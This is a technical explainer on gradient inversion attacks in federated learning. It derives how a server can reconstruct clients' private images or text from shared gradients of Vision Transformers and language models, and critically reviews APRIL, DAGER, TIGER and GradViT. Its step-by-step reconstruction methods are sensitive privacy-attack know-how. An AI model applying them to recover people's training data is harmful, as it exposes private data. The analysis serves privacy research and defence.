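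The gradient of the position embedding is therefore the list of error vectors, in order. It has 197 rows, and the attacker sets aside the row for the class token.

Stack the 196 error vectors as the rows of a matrix D and the 196 patches as the rows of a matrix X. The sum above becomes

S = DᵀX

The attacker knows S and D. If the error vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, there is exactly one solution:

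X = (DDᵀ)⁻¹DS

A small case shows how this works. Suppose an image has two patches of two pixel values each, and each token has two channels. The patches are x₁ = (3, 1) and x₂ = (0, 2), and the error vectors are δ₁ = (1, 0) and δ₂ = (1, 2). The two products are

δ₁ᵀx₁ = [[3, 1], [0, 0]] and δ₂ᵀx₂ = [[0, 2], [0, 4]]

and the client sends their sum, S = [[3, 3], [0, 4]], as the patch-embedding gradient. It also sends (1, 0) and (1, 2) as the position-embedding gradient. The attacker takes the channels one at a time:

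1. In channel 1, both error vectors have a 1, so the top row of S means that x₁ + x₂ = (3, 3).
2. In channel 2, the error vectors have 0 and 2, so the bottom row means that 2x₂ = (0, 4).
3. Hence x₂ = (0, 2), and x₁ = (3, 3) − (0, 2) = (3, 1).

The attack recovers each patch in its correct position because each row of the position-embedding gradient corresponds to one position. It therefore avoids the shuffled patches and visible seams seen in gradient matching.

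In ViT-B/16, each of the 768 pixel slots in a patch gives the attacker 768 equations for 196 unknowns. The surplus equations let the attacker check a reconstruction without seeing the original. All the equations agree up to rounding error if the update came from one image, and they almost certainly contradict each other if it came from several. *No More Guessing* points out that most attacks give the attacker no way to tell whether a reconstruction is correct.

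This argument rests on the definitions of the two layers, not on experiments. The closest attack with published tests is APRIL (Attention Privacy Leakage), a closed-form attack by Lu and colleagues that takes its equations from the attention layer instead.

### When the solution is exact

The derivation assumes one image, one gradient step, and a client that trains both embeddings and shares their gradients. It also needs independent error vectors and enough numerical precision.

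The attack also works if a client takes several plain gradient steps on the same image, because the patches are raw pixels and stay the same while the weights change. Each step adds more terms δᵢᵀxᵢ with the same xᵢ to the total change in the patch embedding weights, and the total change in the position embedding gives the matching sum of error vectors. The attacker can solve the same system with these totals and doesn't need to know the learning rate, since the learning rate scales both sides equally. Random cropping or flipping between steps would break this, as would the Adam optimiser, which rescales every entry of the gradient separately.

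The patches' error vectors can all be independent only if there are at least as many channels as patches. ViT-B/16 meets this condition, with 768 channels for 196 patches. With patches of 8 × 8 pixels, it would have 784 patches and fail the condition.

A wide network can still fail this condition. An example is a transformer with one attention layer, no normalisation and twelve heads, which classifies from the class token alone. A patch can affect the result only through its key and value in each head. The key's error is a multiple of the class token's query, and the value's error is a multiple of the error at the head's output. Each head therefore contributes the same two directions for every patch, so all 196 error vectors together span at most 24 dimensions. In a deeper network, the MLPs and further attention layers change each token's error differently, which makes independence likely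 in ViT-B/16, but some directions in D may still be far weaker than others.

Weak directions matter because they amplify rounding error. In the worst case, the relative error in the solution is roughly the rounding error multiplied by the condition number of D, which is the ratio between its strongest and weakest directions. With a condition number of 10,000, gradients in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, would still give pixel values to about three digits, enough for an ordinary photograph. Gradients in 16-bit arithmetic keep only about three digits, so the solution could be mostly noise.

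### What a frozen position embedding leaves

If the client freezes the position embedding, or trains it but keeps its gradient private, the attacker has S but not D. Each row of S is still a weighted sum of the patches. When the error vectors are linearly independent and the patches are too, the rows of S span the same 196-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional patch space as the patches.

The attacker knows this subspace but not which points in it are the patches. In the small example, patches (3, 3) and (0, 4) with error vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also give S = [[3, 3], [0, 4]]. In general, for any invertible 196 × 196 matrix M, the patches MX, with suitably altered error vectors, fit S as well as X does. Some choices of M just reorder the patches, so the attacker also can't tell from the subspace where any patch belongs.

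Knowing the subspace still narrows the search. Describing a patch within it takes 196 coefficients instead of 768 pixel values, so the whole image has 38,416 unknowns instead of 150,528. A server that suspects a client of holding a particular photograph could also cut the photograph into patches and check whether they lie in the subspace.

*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* shows how a bias in the patch embedding narrows the possibilities a little further. Many implementations have this bias, and its gradient is the sum of the error vectors. Dividing each row of S by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives a weighted sum of patches whose weights add to one. In the example, the bias gradient is (2, 2), so the rows become (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 2). The line through those two points also passes through (3, 1). The attacker therefore knows that both patches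 lie on this line, but not where. In ViT-B/16, the corresponding set has 195 dimensions.

The paper applies this to batches of inputs in fully connected and convolutional networks, not to transformer patches. It uses the subspace as a constraint in gradient matching. Dividing by a number close to zero magnifies rounding errors, so the method discards any row whose bias gradient has a magnitude below 10⁻⁸ and gives more weight to remaining rows with larger bias gradients.

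The paper also notes that the rank of a layer's gradient usually reveals the batch size. For ViT-B/16, rank 196 would indicate one image and rank 392 would indicate two. This stops working at four images, because their 784 patches can span the entire 768-dimensional space, and the subspace then no longer excludes any candidate embeddings.

An attacker could combine the subspace with the gradients of all the later layers, but those gradients don't necessarily lead to the right image. When Lu and colleagues withheld the position gradient, ordinary gradient matching converged on twin data, which are meaningless inputs whose gradients nearly equal those of the real image.

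### APRIL's two theorems

APRIL recovers the tokens first, then the pixels. As before, Z holds the tokens as rows, with Q = ZW_Q, K = ZW_K and V = ZW_V. We assume that the tokens go straight into self-attention and that the client shares ∇W_Q, ∇W_K and ∇W_V, the gradients of the three weight matrices.

The first theorem of Lu and colleagues is that anyone who also knows ∂L/∂Z can recover Z from a linear system:

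(∂L/∂Z)ᵀZ = W_Q(∇W_Q)ᵀ + W_K(∇W_K)ᵀ + W_V(∇W_V)ᵀ

The proof uses the chain rule twice.

1. The tokens affect the loss only through Q, K and V, so ∂L/∂Z = (∂L/∂Q)W_Qᵀ + (∂L/∂K)W_Kᵀ + (∂L/∂V)W_Vᵀ.
2. For a linear layer, the weight gradient is the input times the error at the output, so ∇W_Q = Zᵀ(∂L/∂Q), and likewise for K and V.
3. Transposing the first equation and multiplying it by Z gives W_Q(∂L/∂Q)ᵀZ as its first term. By the second equation, (∂L/∂Q)ᵀZ is the transpose of ∇W_Q. The same substitution works in the other two terms.

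The server knows every term on the right-hand side. The proof uses only the three linear maps applied to the tokens as they enter attention. It doesn't involve the softmax, so APRIL avoids the obstacle that stops R-GAP.

The second theorem supplies the missing derivative, ∂L/∂Z. The position embedding P is added to the patch embedding, so ∂L/∂Z = ∂L/∂P, as derived above.

The attacker then solves for the tokens with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution when a matrix isn't square. The solution is Z = ((∂L/∂P)ᵀ)⁺B, where B is the right-hand side of the first theorem. For p tokens with c channels each, there are p × c unknowns and c × c equations. Lu and colleagues consider the system solvable because c is much larger than p in most designs. They state in their theorem that the solution is unique, but this also requires the error vectors to be independent.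 Finally, the attacker subtracts the position embedding from Z and applies the pseudo-inverse of E to get the pixels.

This leak occurs because the gradient of the position embedding equals the gradient of the tokens, as the conference paper *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) explains. The spatial pattern that the embedding has learned is not the cause, since the closed-form attack uses the values of P only as a known quantity to subtract. A position embedding full of random numbers would leak just as much if the client trained it and shared its gradient. A later paper by the same group, *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a less accurate explanation. It observes that neighbouring patches end up with similar position embeddings and calls these spatial relationships "key factors resulting in privacy leakage".

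### Why APRIL needs attention to come first

In a standard Vision Transformer, tokens pass through layer normalisation before attention, and a skip connection runs around the attention layer. The first theorem doesn't apply when either is present.

With layer normalisation, the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V multiply the normalised tokens U = LN(Z). The right-hand side that the server computes is then (∂L/∂U)ᵀU. The position gradient gives ∂L/∂Z, and converting it to ∂L/∂U requires each token's mean and variance, which the attacker doesn't know.

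The skip connection gives the tokens a second path to the loss, so the position gradient is the sum of the errors that come back through attention and through the skip connection. The right-hand side contains only the attention error, which the server cannot separate from the sum.

Lu and colleagues therefore run the closed-form attack on a modified transformer, Architecture A, whose attention layer comes directly after the position embedding and has no skip connection around it. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the attack "limited to use in real-world Transformer designs". For Architecture B, which has the same structure as ViT-B/16, they use an optimisation attack that gives the position gradient extra weight.

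The patch-embedding gradient gets around both obstacles. Multiplying S by E gives

SE = Σᵢ δᵢᵀ(xᵢE) = Σᵢ δᵢᵀ(zᵢ − pᵢ)

where zᵢ is token i. The attacker knows every δᵢ and pᵢ, and can add Σᵢ δᵢᵀpᵢ to get Σᵢ δᵢᵀzᵢ. Together with the class token's term, which is also known, this is the matrix (∂L/∂Z)ᵀZ that APRIL assembles from the attention gradients. Nothing in this calculation depends on which layers follow the embedding. In exact arithmetic, then, an unmodified ViT-B/16 also gives away a single image, provided that its error vectors are independent. APRIL's restriction to a special architecture comes from its choice of gradients.

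### Tests on single images

Lu and colleagues report that their closed-form attack on Architecture A reconstructs images almost identical to the originals. They support this with example pictures, because their similarity scores cover only the optimisation attacks on Architecture B.

They also varied the number of channels, trying 768, 384, 192 and 96. At 768 the image leaked completely. They found solid protection only at a small width, about half the number of patches, and doubted that such a narrow network could classify accurately. A shortage of equations may explain the protection. With 197 tokens and 192 channels, the system is only five equations short for each unknown channel, so the least-squares solution can still come close. With 96 channels, more than half the necessary equations are missing. At that width the patch embedding also reduces 768 pixel values to 96 numbers, so even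 perfectly recovered tokens would no longer determine the patches. The test doesn't separate this effect from that of the missing equations.

Other researchers have run APRIL on ViT-Small, which has 384 channels. In *Enhanced Security with Encrypted Vision Transformer in Federated Learning*, Aso, Shiota and Kiya (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, with five simulated clients, and recovered recognisable content from the unprotected gradients. In *Enhancing Security Using Random Binary Weights in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Sawada, Imaizumi and Kiya (2024) used a similar set-up and wrote that APRIL "fully disclosed" the training image. The attack failed when the client set the position gradient to zero, which follows from the formula because the pseudo-inverse of a zero matrix is zero.

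These results may not apply to an unmodified transformer. Sawada and colleagues describe a model with layer normalisation before attention and a skip connection around it, but they give APRIL's original formula, which doesn't hold for such a model. They based their attack on code from a public library and don't say whether they changed the model's first block to suit the attack.

The images were also easy to recover, because a CIFAR-10 picture enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels wide has almost no fine detail in each 16-pixel patch, which covers little more than two original pixels across. ViT-Small's patch embedding maps a patch's 768 pixel values to 384 channels, and its pseudo-inverse can restore only the part of the patch that survives this mapping. These smooth patches probably lose little, but patches from a sharp photograph could lose more. Solving S = DᵀX directly would avoid this loss,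 because it never inverts E, and 384 channels are enough to separate 196 patches.

### How much disturbance the equations tolerate

*Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation of Gradients and Training Images* (Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues, 2026) also tests APRIL against a pretrained ViT-Small, using 16 enlarged CIFAR-10 images. APRIL restored the images with high accuracy from unaltered gradients, but it restored only parts of them when randomly chosen gradient entries were set to zero at rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

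Those rates are tiny. At the lower rate, about one of the 75,648 entries in ViT-Small's position gradient becomes zero, along with about four of the 442,368 entries in its first set of query, key and value gradients. Sawada, Imaizumi and Kiya (2026), in *FLRSP*, explain the effect simply by noting that zeros stop APRIL's equations from holding.

APRIL's equations magnify the error from a false zero in ∇W_Q. Each entry of ∇W_Q enters a whole column of W_Q(∇W_Q)ᵀ, so one false zero disturbs every equation for one token channel. The last step, applying the pseudo-inverse of E, then spreads the error from that channel over all the pixels of each patch.

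An attacker who used the patch-embedding gradient could cope better with so few zeros. A false zero in S spoils one equation for one pixel slot, and a false zero in D spoils one channel's equations. Exact zeros are easy to spot, and the attack needs only 196 of ViT-Small's 384 channels, so the attacker could discard the affected equations and solve the rest. This would fail if the client zeroed a large share of the entries, because every channel would then contain false zeros.

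The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that APRIL tolerates more noise. In their tests, Gaussian noise did not stop the attack when the noise variance was below a tenth of the gradient's norm. For Laplacian noise, which has more extreme values, the threshold was a hundredth. But they used a different model. A variance and a norm also have different units, so the same threshold could mean weak noise for one gradient and strong noise for another. The two papers therefore don't settle how precise a gradient APRIL needs.

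### Why batches fail

Lu and colleagues' closed-form attack recovers only one image from a batch, however many images the client used. They describe it as showing "perplexing patterns of tanglement" with almost no useful information about any of the originals. By contrast, R-GAP's reconstructions from a batch look like the original images laid over each other.

With M images, image m has its own error vectors Dₘ and its own tokens Zₘ. The client averages the gradients, so the attacker ends up solving

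(average of Dₘ)ᵀ Z = average of (DₘᵀZₘ)

The average of the products generally differs from the product of the averages. For example, if two images each have one single-channel token, with values 3 and 5 and errors 2 and −1, the errors average 0.5, and so do the products, 6 and −5. The attacker computes 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which isn't between 3 and 5. This result is a weighted sum of the tokens, with weights 2 and −1. Because errors can have either sign, the weights can be negative or greater than one.

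Recovery gets worse with many tokens, because each recovered token also contains a mixture of tokens from other positions in every image of the batch. The weights on any other position sum to zero across the batch, so this unwanted content would cancel if all the images were the same. It remains when the images differ, so the output doesn't look like overlaid photographs.

The direct solution from the patch-embedding gradient fails in the same way, because the attacker needs each image's own error vectors and the client sends only the same averaged ones. It fails even for small batches, which leave the attacker with enough equations. Three images, for example, contain 451,584 pixel values, fewer than the 589,824 entries of S.

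## What the gradients of attention layers contain

The closed-form attacks on the patch and position embeddings fail on batches. The gradients of the attention layers don't determine any pixel directly, but for small batches they reveal the subspace that contains all the tokens. Attacks on language models can recover whole texts from this subspace by checking every word in the vocabulary against it. Attacks on Vision Transformers can't check every possible image patch in the same way.

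### A product of tokens and error signals

Each attention layer in ViT-B/16 normalises its tokens and then multiplies them by the query, key and value matrices. Let U hold the normalised tokens of the whole batch, one per row, so that the queries are Q = UW_Q. Let gᵢ be the error signal of token i, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to its query. By the rule for linear layers used earlier, the gradient is

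∇W_Q = UᵀG = Σᵢ uᵢᵀgᵢ

where uᵢ is row i of U and the matrix G has the error signals as its rows. The key and value gradients have the same form, with their own error signals.

Each column of ∇W_Q is a weighted sum of the n tokens, with weights from G, so the gradient's rank is at most n.

Suppose a layer has three channels and two tokens, u₁ = (1, 0, 2) and u₂ = (0, 1, 1), with error signals g₁ = (1, 2, 1) and g₂ = (3, −1, 2). The columns of the gradient are

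- u₁ + 3u₂ = (1, 3, 5)
- 2u₁ − u₂ = (2, −1, 3)
- u₁ + 2u₂ = (1, 2, 4)

In each column, the third number is twice the first plus the second, so the attacker knows that both tokens lie on the plane c₃ = 2c₁ + c₂, but not where on it.

The columns span the whole token subspace if the error signals are linearly independent. *DAGER* (2024), a paper on an attack against language models, proves this. The columns are sums of tokens, so their span lies inside the tokens' span. Multiplying Uᵀ by a matrix with n independent rows doesn't lower its rank, so the two spans have the same dimension and are therefore equal.

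ViT-B/16 represents each image as 197 tokens with 768 channels each. Three images have 591 tokens, too few to span the 768-dimensional space, so their subspace still excludes some vectors. Four images have 788 tokens, which can span the whole space, and the subspace then excludes nothing. The limit is also three images in the first layer, where the class token is the same for every image and the counts are 589 and 785. A wider network leaks more, and with 1,024 channels the limit is five images.

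The last layer is an exception because ViT-B/16 classifies from the class token alone, so no other token's query in that layer affects the loss. Each image contributes only one non-zero error signal to the query gradient, so the gradient's rank is at most the number of images. The key and value gradients each have a rank of at most 12 per image, one for each head. An attacker has to use earlier layers to recover the full token subspace.

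This subspace resembles the one that the patch-embedding gradient gives for raw patches, but it is available even if the client freezes both embeddings. It also contains position information, because each token includes its position embedding.

### Checking a vocabulary against the subspace

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a token by looking up a vector in a fixed table. GPT-2's table, for example, has about 50,000 entries, each with 768 channels. A random vector has zero probability of lying exactly in a given proper subspace, so an entry that does lie in it was almost certainly in the client's text.

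The DAGER attack uses this in three steps.

1. The attacker computes an orthonormal basis for the columns of the first layer's query gradient.
2. For every vocabulary entry at every position, the attacker computes the token and its distance from the subspace, and keeps the entry if the distance is below a small threshold.
3. The attacker combines the surviving entries into sequences, runs them through the first layer, and checks the results against the subspace of the second layer.

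In one test on GPT-2, the client's batch had 32 sequences totaling 391 tokens, about as many as two images have. The first layer's subspace reduced the candidates for the opening word from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. The second layer's subspace left exactly the 32 correct ones.

The third step is easy in GPT-2 because each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the attacker can extend a correct beginning one token at a time and test each extension. In BERT, every token attends to every other, so the attacker must test complete sequences, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in individual words, with 100 for a perfect match. On film reviews, the attack scored 100 for single sequences from either model. With eight sequences, it still scored 100 on GPT-2 but only 37.1 on BERT. Vision Transformers resemble BERT in this respect because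 each patch attends to all the others.

The number of channels also limits the attack. On the same reviews, its score against GPT-2 fell from 98.0 with 32 sequences to 2.8 with 64, as the number of tokens passed the model's 768 channels. On LLaMA-2 7B, which has 4,096 channels, the attack recovered batches of 128 sequences almost perfectly. It also works after several local training steps, scoring 95.4 on GPT-2 after ten passes over 16 sequences in minibatches of four.

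### Minimising the distance instead

A fixed threshold works poorly when the gradient is imprecise, because rounding or noise moves the correct tokens out of the subspace. *TIGER*, published in June 2026, replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous search. The attacker starts from random token vectors Z̄ and runs them through the first 15 layers. With hᵢˡ for the resulting input of token i to layer l, scaled to length one, and Pˡ for the projection onto that layer's subspace, the attacker solves

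minimise over Z̄: Σₗ Σᵢ ‖hᵢˡ − Pˡhᵢˡ‖²

The scaling prevents the search from reducing the distance by shrinking the vectors to zero. After the search, the attacker replaces each vector with the nearest vocabulary entry. Unlike gradient matching, this attack doesn't compute a dummy gradient, so it needs neither the label nor a full backward pass through the network.

In models where every token attends to every other, several dummy sequences can converge on the same correct sequence and still satisfy this objective, because they all lie in the subspace. To prevent this, the TIGER attack adds a second term that requires the dummy tokens, taken together, to span the observed subspace. Without this term, ROUGE-1 for batches of four fell from 72.2 to 41.4, and in three of ten attacks all four reconstructions were of the same sequence.

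The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for sequences of 16 tokens, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every gradient entry. In Gemma-3-4B, as in GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, while in EmbeddingGemma-300M, as in BERT, it also attends to later ones.

| Model and batch | No noise | σ = 10⁻⁵ | σ = 10⁻⁴ | σ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 1 sequence | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
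| Gemma-3-4B, 8 sequences | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M, 1 sequence | 90.8 | 48.1 | – | – |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M, 16 sequences | 60.3 | 22.3 | – | – |

On EmbeddingGemma without noise, the attack is far stronger than LAMP, a gradient-matching attack with a language-model prior, which scored 9.8 and 23.3 on the same two batch sizes. With the smallest amount of noise, the attack loses this advantage for batches of 16 sequences, where LAMP scored 22.9. Rounding weakens the attack less than noise does. For batches of four, storing the gradients in a 16-bit format lowered its score from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma-3-4B and from 72.2 to 65.5 on EmbeddingGemma.

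### The tests under differential privacy

*TIGER* describes these results as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect what the client releases. To guarantee this limit, a client usually clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, then adds noise in proportion to that maximum. The tests add noise but don't use clipping or a privacy budget, which measures the strength of the guarantee. They therefore show that the attack works despite some noise, but not that it defeats differential privacy.

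The attack tests also used only modest noise, with σ no higher than 10⁻³. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on a question-answering task was largely unaffected until σ exceeded 10⁻², so on that task a client could apparently add ten times as much noise as the tests used and lose little accuracy.

The claim to be first is doubtful as well. DAGER scored zero at every noise level in the TIGER experiments, but the DAGER paper includes a version for noisy gradients, which averages the distance over several layers and assumes a fixed rank. That version scored 74.0 at σ = 10⁻⁵ and 20.7 at 10⁻⁴ on single film reviews with GPT-2. The TIGER experiments used the version with fixed thresholds, so the zeros are little evidence of what the subspace still reveals under noise. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and texts.

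### Why image patches are different

Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary that the attacker can check. Pixel values in a stored photograph are discrete, but a 16 × 16 colour patch can take 256⁷⁶⁸ values, a number with about 1,850 digits. The attacker can't list them all, and a vast number of them would lie too close to the subspace for any practical threshold to separate them from the true patches. In the three-channel example, (1, 1, 3) lies on the plane but is neither of the tokens. Some image patch could produce that vector, whereas a language model's vocabulary would be unlikely to contain it.

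As with the patch-embedding subspace, if the server already suspects that the client holds a particular photograph, it can still check. Because these tokens include position, it could also test whether a particular patch appeared at a particular place.

A continuous objective doesn't need a vocabulary until its final step, so it could in principle work on pixels. For one image and ViT-B/16, the first layer's subspace has 197 of the 768 dimensions. This imposes 571 conditions on each patch's 768 pixel values, which leaves the patch free to vary in about 197 dimensions without penalty. Two layers impose about 224,000 conditions on the image's 150,528 pixel values, enough to determine the image if the conditions are independent. With three images, each layer imposes only 177 conditions per patch, so the attacker would need at least five layers.

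However, counting conditions doesn't show that a search would find the right image. Patch order is a particular problem because misplaced patches with corrected pixels, as described earlier, produce the original tokens in a different order. Those tokens lie in every layer's subspace, so the objective gives the scrambled image a perfect score. The attacker would need the gradients of the embeddings, or an image prior that penalises seams, to rule out the scrambled image. Noise may also be a serious obstacle, judging by how quickly the attack weakened on EmbeddingGemma, the model whose attention most resembles a Vision Transformer's.

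The experiments in *DAGER* and *TIGER* use only text, so they provide no evidence about how well either method would work on images. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* uses subspaces on images, but not with transformers. Two studies of Vision Transformers instead ran ordinary gradient matching with only some of the gradients.

### Leaving out layers and components

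Hatamizadeh and colleagues repeated their GradViT attack on ViT-B/16 with parts of the gradient missing, using batches of eight ImageNet photographs.

| Gradients matched | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.515 | 0.295 |
| All except layers 1 to 4 | 13.982 | 0.412 |
| All except layers 5 to 8 | 11.086 | 0.555 |
| All except layers 9 to 12 | 10.284 | 0.598 |
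| Attention only | 13.559 | 0.408 |
| MLP only | 12.256 | 0.568 |

They conclude that deeper layers are more informative and that attention gradients matter most. Attention gradients gave better reconstructions than MLP gradients, although the attention blocks have only half as many parameters. Without gradients from the last four layers, the reconstructions' PSNR was just 0.3 decibels above that of random noise.

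Eight images have 1,576 tokens, twice the number of channels, so the tokens can fill the whole space and the subspace argument doesn't explain attention's advantage here. The low rank also isn't unique to attention. The first layer of each MLP block is a linear layer applied to every token, so its gradient is also a product of tokens and error signals.

*How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar test on a ViT-B, supplying the attack of Geiping and colleagues with the gradients of one type of layer at a time.

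| Gradients matched | Parameters (millions) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.65 | 43.70 ± 1.84 |
| Patch and position embeddings | 0.59 | 67.43 ± 5.03 |
| Attention | 28.34 | 39.61 ± 2.76 |
| MLP | 56.66 | 36.98 ± 2.59 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.05 | 36.57 ± 2.56 |
| Classification head | 0.01 | 19.01 ± 3.89 |

These scores are far higher than GradViT's, probably because the images were much smaller. A patch embedding for 16-pixel patches alone has about 590,000 parameters, so the total for both embeddings allows for only a few positions. This is consistent with 32-pixel images cut into four patches.

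Small images also make the weaker sources look more informative than they would be for larger images. The layer normalisation gradients contain more than ten numbers for each of the 3,072 pixel values in a 32-pixel image. For a 224-pixel image, they would contain only about one number for every three or four pixel values, too few to determine the image without a prior.

Both studies found that attention layers leak more than MLP blocks, but the gap is only 1.3 decibels in one and 2.6 decibels, about one standard deviation, in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute attention's leakage to its wide receptive field, but their test only compares scores and doesn't isolate that cause.

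### What the ablations can show

Such scores don't measure how much information the gradients contain. The embeddings' gradients alone gave a much better reconstruction than all the gradients together, 67.43 decibels against 43.70, even though the full set includes the embeddings' gradients and so can't contain less information. The search does worse with the full set, perhaps because the other layers' gradients are harder to match and dominate the objective. The high score for the embeddings fits the exact solution derived in the previous section.

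Leaving out the gradients of layers 1 to 4 does the attack little harm, but those gradients may still contain a lot of information that the other layers' gradients duplicate. Hatamizadeh and colleagues could have tested this by running the attack with only layers 1 to 4, but they don't report doing so.

Removing layers also changes the balance of the objective. GradViT sums the gradient differences of all layers and weighs the total against several image priors. If the deepest layers have the largest gradients, leaving them out shrinks the gradient term most and gives the priors more influence. The drop in quality could then come partly from loss weights that no longer suit the changed objective.

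What an attacker can get from a layer depends on the method as well as the layer. The two kinds of attack differ most clearly on the last layer. Its query gradient reveals only one dimension of the token subspace per image, yet GradViT's performance dropped most without the group of layers that includes it.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that their layer results could guide defences, for example by having clients share some gradients separately. Withholding the gradients of the last four layers would have nearly defeated their attack. But it would still expose the embedding gradients, which reveal a single image, and the token subspaces of the first two layers, which are all that DAGER needs to recover text.

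## Gradient matching with priors made for transformers

An attacker who receives a gradient averaged over a batch can't solve for the pixels directly and has to use gradient matching instead. Researchers have designed two versions of it for Vision Transformers. Lu and colleagues add a term for the position embedding to the usual gradient distance, and they call this attack APRIL, the same name as their closed-form method. GradViT, by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, adds several image priors, one of which comes from a separate convolutional network.

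### A separate term for the position embedding

Write g for the client's gradient, g′ for the dummy gradient, and g_P and g′_P for the parts that belong to the position embedding. The optimisation version of APRIL solves

minimise over x′: ‖g′ − g‖² − α · ⟨g′_P, g_P⟩ / (‖g′_P‖ ‖g_P‖)

The first part is the squared distance of Zhu and colleagues. The second, weighted by α, is the cosine similarity between the two position gradients, which the attacker wants to be high. As in any gradient matching, the attacker reads the label from the last layer, starts from Gaussian noise and adjusts the pixels step by step.

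In ViT-B/16, the position embedding has 151,296 of the 86 million parameters, or about 0.2%. In a plain squared distance, its influence depends on the size of its gradient. Cosine similarity ignores size, so α alone determines how much the position gradient matters. This should help the attack recover patch order, because misplaced patches put the rows of the position gradient in the wrong order, and the new term penalises that directly.

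Lu and colleagues tested the attack on 500 single images from each of three datasets. MNIST consists of small pictures of handwritten digits.

| Attack | SSIM, MNIST | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.056 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.833 | 0.635 | 0.029 |
| TAG | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.062 |
| APRIL | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.099 |

The attack of Zhu and colleagues uses nearly the same loss without the cosine term, so comparing the first and last rows is close to an ablation of that term. The term helps on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the small images were already easy to reconstruct without it. For the small images, Lu and colleagues used a transformer with four layers and 384 channels, which they describe as having four patches. Their parameter count for MNIST implies 16 patches and a class token, so they may have meant four patches per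 side. Both numbers are far below the 196 patches of an ImageNet photograph.

The best of the four SSIM scores on ImageNet was 0.099, which is poor. The mean squared error was 1.092, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1, so Lu and colleagues must have measured it on rescaled pixels. With the usual scaling, which gives each colour channel a variance of about one, a blank image of the average colour would also have an error of about 1, so by this measure the typical reconstruction was little or no closer to the original than a blank image.

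The example pictures look better than the scores suggest. Lu and colleagues describe some reconstructions that show the colour and shape of the main object, and others with block artefacts, especially for high-contrast images. But the pictures in their main comparison come from Architecture A, their simplified transformer, while the scores come from Architecture B, which has the structure of a real one. They also report that reconstructions stayed recognisable when they raised the batch size from 4 to 24, but they support this only with pictures.

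### The terms of GradViT

GradViT starts from random noise too, but it minimises a longer sum:

Γ(t)·L_grad + Υ(t)·R_image + α₁·R_patch + α₂·R_reg + α₃·R_prior

Here Γ(t) and Υ(t) are weights that change with the iteration t.

**Gradient matching.** L_grad adds up the distances between dummy and client gradients, one layer at a time:

L_grad(x′) = Σₗ ‖g′ₗ − gₗ‖

Because the distances aren't squared, layers with small gradients have more influence than in APRIL's first term. The attacker needs labels to compute the dummy gradient, and infers them using Yin and colleagues' rule, by finding the most negative entries in the last layer's gradient. The rule assumes that features are never negative, but a transformer's can be. It can still work because the factor pᵢ − 1 for a true class is usually much larger in magnitude than pᵢ for a wrong one, so the true class's row tends to have the largest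 positive and most negative entries.

A Vision Transformer has no batch normalisation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues run the dummy images through a ResNet-50 that is separate from the federated model. R_image has the same form as GradInversion's penalty but uses the running averages stored in that ResNet-50 as its reference. The ResNet-50 was trained without labels, using the self-supervised method MoCo v2. Its averages describe photographs in general and contain no information about the client's images.

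**Patch borders.** For patches P pixels wide and an image of H by W pixels, with rows and columns counted from zero,

R_patch(x′) = Σₖ ‖x′[row Pk] − x′[row Pk − 1]‖ + Σₖ ‖x′[column Pk] − x′[column Pk − 1]‖

where k runs from 1 to H/P − 1 in the first sum and to W/P − 1 in the second. With 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel image, there are 13 horizontal and 13 vertical borders. The first term of the first sum compares row 16, the top row of the second line of patches, with row 15, the bottom row of the first. Unlike total variation, this term acts only where patches meet.

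**Agreement across seeds.** As in GradInversion, the attacker runs several searches from different random starting points, then aligns and averages their results. R_reg is the distance between a reconstruction and that average.

R_prior contains total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

The schedule has two stages of 60,000 iterations each. In the first, Υ, the weight of the borrowed statistics, is zero. In the second, the attacker raises it to 0.2 and lowers the weight of the gradient term from 0.004 to 0.002. Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain that the gradient distance is very sensitive to abrupt pixel changes early on, and that minimising both terms from the start leads to poor solutions. By the end of the first stage, the images already show most of the content but lack detail.

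### What GradViT recovered

On batches of eight ImageNet photographs, GradViT's reconstructions from ViT-B/16 gradients had a PSNR of 15.515 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.295. At that PSNR, the typical pixel is off by about a sixth of the full range, so the pictures are recognisable but have many local errors. A figure caption gives the LPIPS as 0.454, but this is probably a slip, because the paper's tables consistently list 0.295 for ViT-B/16 and show 0.454 as the score for ResNet-50.

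Hatamizadeh and colleagues added the terms one at a time. Every run included total variation and the penalty on large pixel values.

| Terms | Gradient distance left | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching and agreement across seeds | 4.190 | 11.431 | 0.498 |
| + borrowed batch statistics | 3.127 | 11.291 | 0.504 |
| + two-stage schedule | 3.047 | 13.404 | 0.412 |
| + patch borders | 2.326 | 15.515 | 0.295 |

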